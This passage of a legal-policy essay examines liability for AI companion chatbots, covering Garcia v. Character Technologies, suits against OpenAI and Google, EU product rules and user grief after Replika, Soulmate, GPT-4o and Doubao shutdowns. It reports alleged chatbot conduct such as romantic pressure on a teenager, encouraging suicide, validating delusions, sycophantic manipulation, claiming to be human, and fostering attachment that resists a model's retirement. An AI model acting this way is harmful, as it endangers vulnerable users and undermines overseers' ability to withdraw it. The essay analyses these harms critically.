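A therapist who accepts a patient owes them the skill and care of a reasonable member of the profession. The patient doesn't have to argue over whether therapy is a product. A licensing board can also discipline the therapist or take away their licence, even if the patient suffered no loss a court would compensate.

The law on therapists also deals with attachment directly. Therapists use the word *transference* for the feelings, sometimes romantic, that patients direct at them during treatment. In *Simmons v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court held the US government liable for a counsellor who had begun a sexual relationship with a client. The court reasoned that mishandling transference was malpractice, because the client's feelings were a foreseeable part of treatment and managing them was the counsellor's job.

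A chatbot company has no duty comparable to a therapist's. Its product can tell a user that it loves him and ask him to be faithful, conduct that could end a therapist's career. But courts are often reluctant to hold therapists responsible for the suicide of a patient who lives at home. In *Paddock v. Chacko* (1988), a Florida appeals court decided that a psychiatrist had no duty to take custody of an outpatient who later tried to kill herself.

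Some claimants argue that a chatbot was doing a professional's job without a licence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In another suit, described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed dangerous medical advice with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

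Courts have sometimes held unlicensed people who act as doctors to a doctor's standard of care. If a court did the same for a chatbot, a claimant could compare its replies with what a competent clinician would have said. That test is much clearer than asking what consumers expect of a new kind of software. But many users ask a general assistant about their health because they can't reach a doctor, and a company facing that standard might make the assistant refuse to answer.

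### When a clinician recommends a chatbot

Clinicians who recommend a chatbot still owe the patient a duty of care. In a malpractice suit, the court would ask whether a reasonable clinician would have suggested that product to that patient, explained its limits and followed up. A clinician could easily defend suggesting a journaling app to someone with mild anxiety, but not a romantic companion to an isolated patient with delusions. Because clinicians provide a service, courts generally don't hold them strictly liable for defects in the products they prescribe, so the patient would need to show negligence.

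How the clinician and the maker share responsibility would depend partly on the product. Under the American learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription medicines can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor. The maker of a prescription chatbot might rely on the same rule, leaving the clinician to warn the patient about the risk of dependence. The maker of a consumer app would have a weaker argument for relying on the rule, because it deals directly with its customers.

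In jurisdictions that shield AI platforms from liability, a clinician could have to pay damages for a flaw that only the company could have found. A careful clinician would record why they chose the product, warn the patient about dependence and privacy, and ask about both at the next appointment.

Clinicians who never mention chatbots may also face claims eventually. No settled legal standard appears to require them to ask patients about chatbot use. But courts look at professional guidance when deciding what a reasonable clinician does, and guidance encouraging such questions has begun to appear. The therapist who treated Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, did not know he was using a chatbot.

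### The allegations in *Garcia*

Sewell died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The fullest judicial account of the case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the suit could go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and Garcia never had to prove them at trial.

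According to the complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas worked on a conversational model at Google and wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused on safety and fairness grounds. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The two men left and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying it with computing services in 2023. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired both founders.

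Sewell installed the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. He talked to a character presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The Daenerys character told him that it loved him and asked him not to take a romantic interest in other women. Conversations with another character became sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without Daenerys and that he felt he had fallen in love.

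He spent more time alone in his room, left his basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. As his schoolwork and mental health declined, his parents took him to the therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. It urged him to come as soon as possible, and he died shortly after.

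If these allegations are true, Sewell was attached and dependent. His parents and therapist were trying to help him, but none of them knew what he was attached to.

### A product for some purposes

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. The defendants had argued that Character.AI is a service, so product liability could not apply. Florida courts have no fixed definition of a product, and the standard examples are physical, such as cars and chairs. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, including in suits by families who blamed a killing on a violent video game.

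Conway drew on an earlier Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit the claimant, who said the Lyft app was distracting. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

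Conway classed four complaints as being about design: the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. The mannerisms matter most for attachment. Characters stammered and wrote "Uhm", and an ellipsis appeared while they were supposedly typing. A claimant could therefore argue, at least in Conway's court, that a humanlike manner was a defect. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as complaints about content, but reasoned that they had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

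Garcia also argued that the defendants owed Sewell a duty because they had a special relationship with him. Conway found no authority for this, since earlier cases depended on physical custody, such as a hospital's over a patient. She accepted another argument for a duty, that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control it. Character Technologies' duty therefore came from releasing a risky product, whereas a therapist's comes from the relationship with the patient. A character's declarations of love did not create that kind of duty for the company.

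Conway also allowed a claim for failure to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known of its dangers. A claim for deceptive trade practices also went ahead, in which Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed Daenerys was real. Most adults who become attached know they are talking to software, so they would struggle to make the same claim.

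She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for conduct to be outrageous enough, and everything here had happened on a screen. The conduct was also aimed at Sewell, not his mother. It is strange that the claim whose name best describes emotional manipulation was the one that failed, though such claims rarely succeed in Florida.

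Google also had to stay in the case, because Conway thought it could be liable as the maker of a component or for aiding Character Technologies. Google told Reuters, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it and Character.AI were entirely separate and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app. Character.AI pointed to recent safety updates and said it looked forward to defending the case on its merits.

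### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. They said Character.AI's output is speech that its users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but at that stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech.

The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. Conway replied that it had not explained how the two were alike. She also quoted a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 social media case. Barrett had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this than like an editor's decision, but she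 did not rule on whether chatbots' words are protected.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects to nearly all of this. He argues that words strung together are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is, and he thinks product liability should never apply to online services. He also rejects Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its expression. In his view, nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app communicates, and the design is itself part of the developer's expression. The free-speech organisation FIRE complains in its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that Conway gave the constitutional questions only a cursory analysis.

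Goldman is right that the line between design and expression is hard to draw for attachment. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app, but a character shows warmth mostly through its words, and "Uhm" is both a design choice and a piece of dialogue. The British researchers, however, could turn a model's relationship-seeking up or down without choosing any particular message. A court could reasonably treat such a setting as design and ask whether the company set it too high, without judging individual sentences. A developer would answer that tone is expressive too, as it is in a novel.

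No higher court resolved the dispute, because the case ended early. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the defendants agreed to settle on 7 January 2026 and that the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement in principle that covered several families. The settlement was still pending in February, when lawyers were disputing fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

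The settlement leaves in place a ruling that other judges may follow or ignore. It does not establish that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company went bankrupt in October 2026, which is another obstacle for families with later claims against it.

### From homework help to *Raine v. OpenAI*

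OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion, and Adam Raine did not use it as one at first. He began using it in September 2024 for help with his studies, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions for harming himself. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition.

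OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports the company's argument that Adam's actions resulted from his misuse of the platform. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, the company also pointed to risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT and said it had directed him to help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and cited chats that allegedly discouraged Adam from seeking help.

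The hundred messages could help OpenAI by suggesting that it had a safeguard that worked repeatedly, or help the family by suggesting that the system repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations still continued. A jury might ask why the product was still talking to a sixteen-year-old about suicide after the fiftieth warning. OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations would help the family argue that the harm was foreseeable, though less than an admission made before Adam died.

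OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. The law fits a forum better than a chatbot, because ChatGPT writes its own replies. But users supply the prompts, and whether Section 230 covers the replies remains unsettled.

### What "only a tool" does in court

The misuse defence is the most familiar legal version of the tool framing. Someone who stands on a chair to change a light bulb and falls may be solely responsible for the fall. Similarly, if ChatGPT is a tool for finding information and drafting text, a user who treats it as a confidant has arguably misused it.

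But calling a chatbot a tool also helps the people suing. Strict liability applies to products, and a tool is a clear example of a product. A company that calls its chatbot a tool when it denies a relationship with the user will have some trouble calling it a service or protected speech when the user sues. Under product law, makers are also expected to anticipate foreseeable misuse, such as people standing on chairs. Evidence that people confide in general assistants is now plentiful, and some of it comes from the companies themselves, so no large developer could call the practice a surprise.

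Claimants describe a relationship to show that a chatbot deeply influenced someone, and a manufactured object with a faulty design to fit the case into product liability. They risk seeming to contradict themselves, but the two descriptions are compatible because a company can manufacture something that people bond with. The legal claim, however, compensates only for the fault and not for the bond.

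### The later suits against OpenAI

In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one seventeen-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). If the claimants can produce those warnings, they would have stronger evidence of foreseeability than any published study. In the suit over Joshua Enneking's death, Tech Justice Law argues that harm was a foreseeable consequence of ChatGPT's humanlike design.

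According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together in February 2026 so that one judge could manage them. The allegations include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The coordination order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the Raine and Enneking suits among others, but does not decide who is liable.

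Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three suits in October and expected them to join these cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon with no history of mental illness, who died after what his father calls "a few conversations" with ChatGPT over three months. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical discussions and convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. Their lawyers say that Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one and Works a reliable source of information.

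These cases involve different degrees of attachment. Hill's lawyers, who present only one side, describe her longing for a person who had died, and the chatbot may have mattered to her mainly as a way to reach them. Mathias Habib's few conversations don't clearly amount to a bond. If his father's account is right, a chatbot could fatally harm someone who was never attached to it, and rules that cover only companionship would miss such a case. The small number of conversations also makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that something else caused the death.

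### Harm to other people

Some claimants never used a chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court over his death. OpenAI failed to get that case paused while the Adams estate's case went ahead in state court, according to the Daily Journal (2026), but the judge was deciding only where and when to hear the dispute.

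OpenAI may answer victims' claims as it has in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Therapists in many states have a similar duty. It depends on the therapist's relationship with the patient and skill in judging the danger. Applying it to chatbot companies would push them to monitor private conversations and report people to the police, and they would often misjudge who is dangerous. A duty not to encourage a user's delusion about a named person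 would be easier to justify, since the company can meet it by changing its product.

### Gemini on a school computer

*Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, November 2026) reports on a suit by parents in North Carolina. They allege that their thirteen-year-old daughter exchanged thousands of messages with Google's Gemini on a school laptop, many of them about anxiety, depression and suicide. This had gone on for months when the school told her parents. She often used AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine. Google had not responded to a request for comment when the article appeared.

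The parents accuse Google of negligence and of supplying a dangerous product that led their once-healthy daughter into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The case has moved from a California state court to federal court.

Google would struggle to argue that this girl had chosen a companion and accepted the risks. A school gave her the computer, and the complaint alleges that Google added AI to its school products without fairly warning parents or administrators. But Google may argue that the school controlled the settings and should have noticed sooner.

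That same week, Google turned off AI tools and its search engine by default for school pupils' accounts. Schools that turn the search engine back on have to accept its AI features. The parents probably can't use the change to prove that the earlier version was defective. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of later safety measures for that purpose, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements.

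### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can avoid some of the families' difficulties. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states that sued in October mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

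The states' allegations address attachment directly, citing some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. No court has tested these claims either. OpenAI is likely to dispute them and might argue that general statements about safety are too vague to deceive anyone.

In a consumer-protection case, a state usually has to prove that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair, not that it caused a particular death, so the court doesn't have to decide whether an unhappy teenager would have died anyway. A state can also ask the court to order changes for all users, while a family's suit mostly leads to compensation.

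However, a case about false safety claims may not change the product much. OpenAI could in principle satisfy a court by making more modest claims, without making the chatbot any easier to stop using. The allegations about dependency therefore matter more for attached users than the main charge does, provided the states pursue them as unfair practices in their own right and not just as evidence that the advertising was false.

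### The European Union's new rules

European claimants will soon have a clearer answer to the first question in *Garcia*, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive was adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 law that did not mention software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under the old rules. Chatbots change so often that courts will presumably have to decide when an updated one counts as new.

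Under the directive, as under American strict liability, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after its release, and the specific needs of its intended group of users. A claimant could argue that confiding is a foreseeable use of a general assistant, and that a companion app intended for lonely people should be safe for them.

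The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Such rules would have helped Garcia when she wanted to see her son's messages.

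Some of the American arguments will reappear under the directive. Its introductory text says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A company could argue that its chatbot's replies are information too, and claimants would answer that the defect lies in the system that produces them, much as Conway distinguished the app from its ideas. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but the company cannot use its terms of service to escape liability.

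The directive covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, so a user could claim for psychosis or a depressive disorder caused by a defective chatbot, even without physical injury. This is considerably more generous to users than the usual American position. A claim still requires both a recognised condition and a defect that caused it, and a user who is heartbroken because a company altered or shut down their companion would probably have neither.

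## What happens when a companion is changed or withdrawn

Software companies often change and retire their products. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails loses little if its replacement writes better ones. But someone attached to a chatbot may want that particular one back even if the replacement is better, just as a better-trained dog wouldn't make up for the death of a family pet.

For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more than any app, brand or car. Only a pet scored higher for mourning, at 75 on a 100-point scale against Replika's 64. The team recruited these users on Replika's official forums with the help of the company's chief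 executive, so they were probably more devoted than most customers.

### Replika's update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The company tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

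Users still had their accounts, and their companions still had the same names. De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction by *identity discontinuity*, a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same one after a change to the software. In earlier psychological research, people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral character and personality. A companion that suddenly rejects the user would therefore seem like someone else, even with the same face.

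The team analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The forums did not turn negative in this way at the same time in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad, and in 40 of them users linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

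Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many people evidently reacted as dissatisfied customers, whether or not they were also grieving.

The team then ran experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. Among 320 people, those told their companion had turned cold rated how much they expected to mourn at about 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those told nothing had changed. An option to go back to the original companion lowered the rating to 39 in the first group but raised it to 16 in the second, perhaps because it made people suspect that something had changed.

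Even improvements can feel like a loss. In another experiment, with 302 users, expected mourning was 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when its new abilities let it talk to thousands of people and be in love with hundreds of them at once. Imagined reactions may differ from real ones, but the results suggest that a company can't predict users' distress from whether its engineers consider a change an improvement.

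An ethnographic study by Anna Hollis describes one such loss. According to the website A11y Paradise, an update changed the speech, gender, memory and relationship status of Xander, the Replika companion of a woman called Andrea. She refused to delete him and kept paying for subscriptions while trying to get her money back. She also tried not to cry in front of her husband. Hollis calls this "digitally disenfranchised grief", meaning grief that others don't regard as legitimate.

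### A week's notice at Soulmate

In September 2023, Soulmate's users got about a week's warning that they would lose their companions, according to Al-Sibai in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Some used the time to say goodbye, including Mike, whose companion was named Anne.

Banks collected written answers from 58 users before and after the closure and found that most experienced it as a death, literal or metaphorical. Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship* reports that one person described the companion as "dead along with the family we created", which included a dog. Users often decided with their companion what to do, and most saved its persona so that they could recreate it on another platform.

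The week's notice made these preparations possible. It may also have made the loss easier to bear, but Banks had no comparison group of users who lost a companion without warning. She recruited her volunteers through a user forum, and people who weren't much bothered by the loss and deleted the app were less likely to see her request there.

The wider research has similar limits. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companions that companies had altered or withdrawn. Users often described sadness, insomnia and something like bereavement. These descriptions came largely from interviews and forum posts rather than clinical diagnoses, and the review found associations but no proof of cause. The studies leave little doubt that some people grieve, but they can't establish how many become ill.

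### Moxie

Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged five to ten that told jokes, played games and chatted with them about their feelings. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. The robots needed a constant connection to AI software in the cloud, so they would stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). The company offered refunds only to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, the Latin Times (2024) reported.

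Parents had to explain the loss of Moxie to children who had started out by completing "missions" to get to know it. Videos circulated of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend (*I don't Want You to Die*, 2025). Embodied promised parents a guide to breaking the news (Jacobs, *Sorry, kid, your robot friend is about to die*, 2024).

The robot was poorly prepared to answer questions about its own shutdown. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that an owner named Heather asked Moxie whether to keep it on her shelf afterwards. Moxie replied that this would be nice because they could keep chatting. An adult might find this answer touching, but a six-year-old might believe that the robot would still be able to talk.

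A toy company could have planned for this from the start, for example by giving the robot a few simple functions that worked offline. After the announcement, people discussed restoring Moxie with open-source software, but that left children dependent on volunteers for access to their robot.

### GPT-4o and the #Keep4o protests

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, a change that would ordinarily count as an upgrade. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, describing GPT-4o as a companion or substitute therapist and its successors as cold and robotic. OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

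Most of the protest posts showed no clear sign of attachment. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship in 402, or 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and complained that its removal without notice had damaged their business. They wanted a reliable tool, and notice would have helped them too. Only 93 posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence.

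Higher test scores did not impress people who missed GPT-4o's manner. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Users also reacted differently to the same change. Among comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a Japanese user compared the old model to a friend and reported crying all morning, while an English-speaking user said only that the new model's performance was uneven.

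### Rebuilding companions in China

In July 2026, as new national rules on humanlike AI took effect, several Chinese companies withdrew user-created chatbot characters from their general assistants. Users lost virtual lovers, friends and relatives. ByteDance gave 11 days' public notice that it would end the feature in Doubao on 15 July, and let users view and save their records for a further three months. Alibaba ended access to the records in Qwen when it withdrew the characters.

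In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how users of RedNote, a Chinese social media app, responded between 10 April and 10 August. They used a language model to pick out 1,556 relevant posts from 4,035, then sampled 120 of them. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of those posts had disappeared. The remaining 89 had 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, which the researchers coded by hand.

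People in these discussions copied character descriptions, chat histories, pictures and voice recordings to other services. Some asked the companion to summarise its personality before it disappeared. Others kept the old account open in case the company relented, and treated the new version as a stand-in.

Users judged whether a rebuilt companion was the same one by testing its memory of conversations, promises and milestones. They also paid attention to its vocabulary and tone, and to whether it still took the initiative and seemed to care. No single feature was decisive. One user felt a companion had returned once its character, its underlying model and their shared memories were restored. Another, after nearly three years with a companion, thought even a copy with the same memories and character might not be the same one.

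Saved chat records often failed to bring a companion back, and one person felt they had lost their lover a second time. A new service might store years of conversation but fail to retrieve the relevant part when the user mentioned it. One rebuilt companion referred to events that had never happened. A different model could also write in a different style from the same character description, so that its loving words lacked the old warmth. If the new app couldn't send unprompted messages, a companion that used to say good morning would now only reply.

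Sometimes the transfer worked, and users reported natural conversations that drew on old details. Running a model on their own computer gave users more control but required equipment and skill, and one commenter had no computer. Users who built their own interface to a company's model could still lose access if the company withdrew the model.

Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed the regulators and compared the companies to students who hadn't been given enough time in an exam. Others suspected that the companies preferred business customers, or wanted to push people from free characters towards products that made money. Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, which remained open. One user argued that if the rules had forced Doubao to act, Maoxiang would have had to close its characters too, and called for a boycott. Another replied that Maoxiang had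 different safeguards and was meant for role-play. The rules banned virtual partners outright only for minors, so adults had some reason to ask why they had lost theirs.

Some angry Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to put pressure on ByteDance. Maoxiang users objected that this would endanger their own companions. Others helped strangers sort and save conversation histories.

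This sample can't show how common these reactions were. RedNote's users are mostly young and urban, people who post may be more upset or more technically skilled than those who don't, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The sampled posts also disappeared unevenly. Of the 34 written after the shutdown, 14 were gone, so the study has the least evidence on how people adapted. Yuan and colleagues did not test the rebuilt companions, and users' theories about the companies' motives are not evidence of those motives. The study ended two months before Doubao's deadline for saving records.

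*After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026) supports part of this account with quantitative data from Weibo, another Chinese platform. The study followed 114 Weibo accounts that posted about Doubao's shutdown both before and after it. Those that used more relational language beforehand, such as talk of companionship or farewell, later posted more about saving records and rebuilding the character. For each 10-percentage-point increase in such language, the odds that a later post mentioned rebuilding were about 50% higher, even after accounting for earlier talk of rebuilding. Relational language was also linked to moving to another service, but that link disappeared after the same adjustment.

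This fits the idea that attached users want a particular companion rather than just a replacement service. But the 114 accounts were unusually active, and the researchers counted reposts and news reports as well as personal stories. They measured public discussion, which doesn't directly show what people felt or did.

### How therapy ends

In *Abrupt Termination*, the blogger inbetweenminds compares these users to patients who lose a therapist without warning, and argues that the loss has the same structure. But a therapist's obligations are very different from those of a companion company. A therapist who drops a patient still in need of care, without reasonable notice or a chance to find someone else, may be liable for abandonment, a recognised form of malpractice. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should prepare clients for the end of therapy, suggest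 other providers where appropriate, and plan for interruptions such as their own illness or death.

Therapists can still end treatment without doing anything professionally wrong, as long as they handle the ending properly. They may retire or stop seeing a client who threatens them, and they should end treatment that is doing harm.

Software makers usually reserve the right to change or stop a service at any time. The law barely addresses a companion whose maker discloses that it is artificial and delivers what it promoted, according to *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*. The promotion may matter, though. Replika advertised a companion that was "always here to listen and talk" and sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99. A court might dismiss the slogan as ordinary advertising, but a customer who had bought a lifetime subscription would have a stronger complaint about losing the service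 after a year.

A therapist has accepted responsibility for a patient's care and a company that sells entertainment has not, which is a fair reason to expect less of the company. But therapists owe duties to patients partly because patients rely on them and they control how treatment ends. Users of a companion app also rely on it, and its maker controls how the service ends. The case for similar duties is strongest for a health chatbot whose maker relies on a therapeutic alliance to make the treatment work.

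*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that when a model is retired, users have none of the things that can soften a human loss. No illness precedes it, contact doesn't taper off, and everyone loses the companion at once. The paper also says these endings come without warning or hope of reunion, which is too sweeping. Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and some Replika and GPT-4o users got their companions back. These exceptions show that companies can soften an ending if they choose to.

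### Against a duty to continue

Requiring companies to keep companions running could spare users the pain of losing them, but it could also keep unsafe products in use. Many #Keep4o protesters wanted OpenAI to preserve GPT-4o, which bereaved families describe in their lawsuits as dangerously sycophantic. Those allegations remain unproven, but a company that comes to believe them should be able to withdraw the model without first persuading its most attached users.

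Users' attachment could make a bad product harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. A legal duty to keep companions running would strengthen this effect, since the more a product encouraged dependence, the harder it would be to remove.

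Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, accept that ending a service is often essential. They describe Character.AI's ban on minors as much needed, although it hurt young people who were attached to its characters. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both vulnerability to a product's closure and the lack of any natural end to the relationship among companions' potentially harmful traits. A companion that a company could never withdraw would remove the risk of closure but make the lack of an ending permanent.

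Companies shouldn't have a duty to keep a companion running when safety requires changing or withdrawing it, but that doesn't excuse doing so carelessly. Replika may have needed to restrict sexual content quickly to keep it from minors, but it could still have told adults what was changing and why. If a company withdraws a model because it is dangerous, that is no reason to delete users' records on the same day.

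### What a company could owe instead

The most obvious of the lesser duties is to give notice. Hollis proposes thirty days, which is more than most of the users described here received. A company has little excuse for giving less before a routine upgrade. If a feature is dangerous, the company could stop it and explain the decision immediately. Some users will spend the month dreading the end, but notice lets them save what matters and arrange other support. It would also have helped the people who only used GPT-4o for work.

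An export should contain the chat history, the character's settings and the user's own material in a readable form, and list what is missing. Yuan and colleagues recommend that the receiving service explain what it can't reproduce, so that nobody expects a file to restore a companion. Some users will want the record as a keepsake even if it can't do that. Letting users read the old conversations for a few months would help those who can't face the decision straight away. But an exported history may contain years of confidences, and moving it to an unfamiliar app creates a new privacy risk.

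A company could make the transition gradual by running the old and new versions side by side for a while. The Replika experiments support letting users return to the old version, although people given that option still expected to mourn more than those whose companion had not changed. Keeping the old version available is expensive, and a company shouldn't do it for a model it considers dangerous. It might instead keep some of the companion's familiar style, remove the harmful behaviour, and tell users plainly that it has done so. Developers could also test major updates with long-term users who volunteer, because new users can't tell whether a companion still seems like itself.

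Companies that withdraw a companion need to do more than link users to another app. Doubao sent its users to a product of the same parent company. Sixth Tone reports that the two services' servers were not connected and that users doubted the transferred characters would resemble the ones they knew. A company with an interest in keeping its customers is a poor judge of whether they need another companion. It could instead refer them to grief support and crisis services, and the provider of a health chatbot could arrange for a clinician to take over. Those referrals help only where human care is available. The forum summary *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* notes that steering people towards human relationships can be paternalistic when they have no accepting community.

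Researchers have not tested most of these measures in a real shutdown. Companies could test them fairly easily by randomly assigning users different lengths of notice or kinds of farewell before a planned shutdown, then asking them months later how they are doing.

A company that runs out of money, as Embodied did, can't pay for any of this. It would have to prepare while it was solvent, by building the export tool and setting aside enough money to keep the servers running for a final month. A regulator could require this before a company sells companionship to children.

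## Laws that regulate the relationship itself

Since 15 July 2026, it has been illegal for a company in China to pander to chatbot users in a way that makes them emotionally dependent on the chatbot and so damages their relationships with other people. A company can't avoid this rule just by calling its product a tool. No American law protects adults in the same way. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and most of these laws restrict the manipulation of minors.

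### China's Interim Measures

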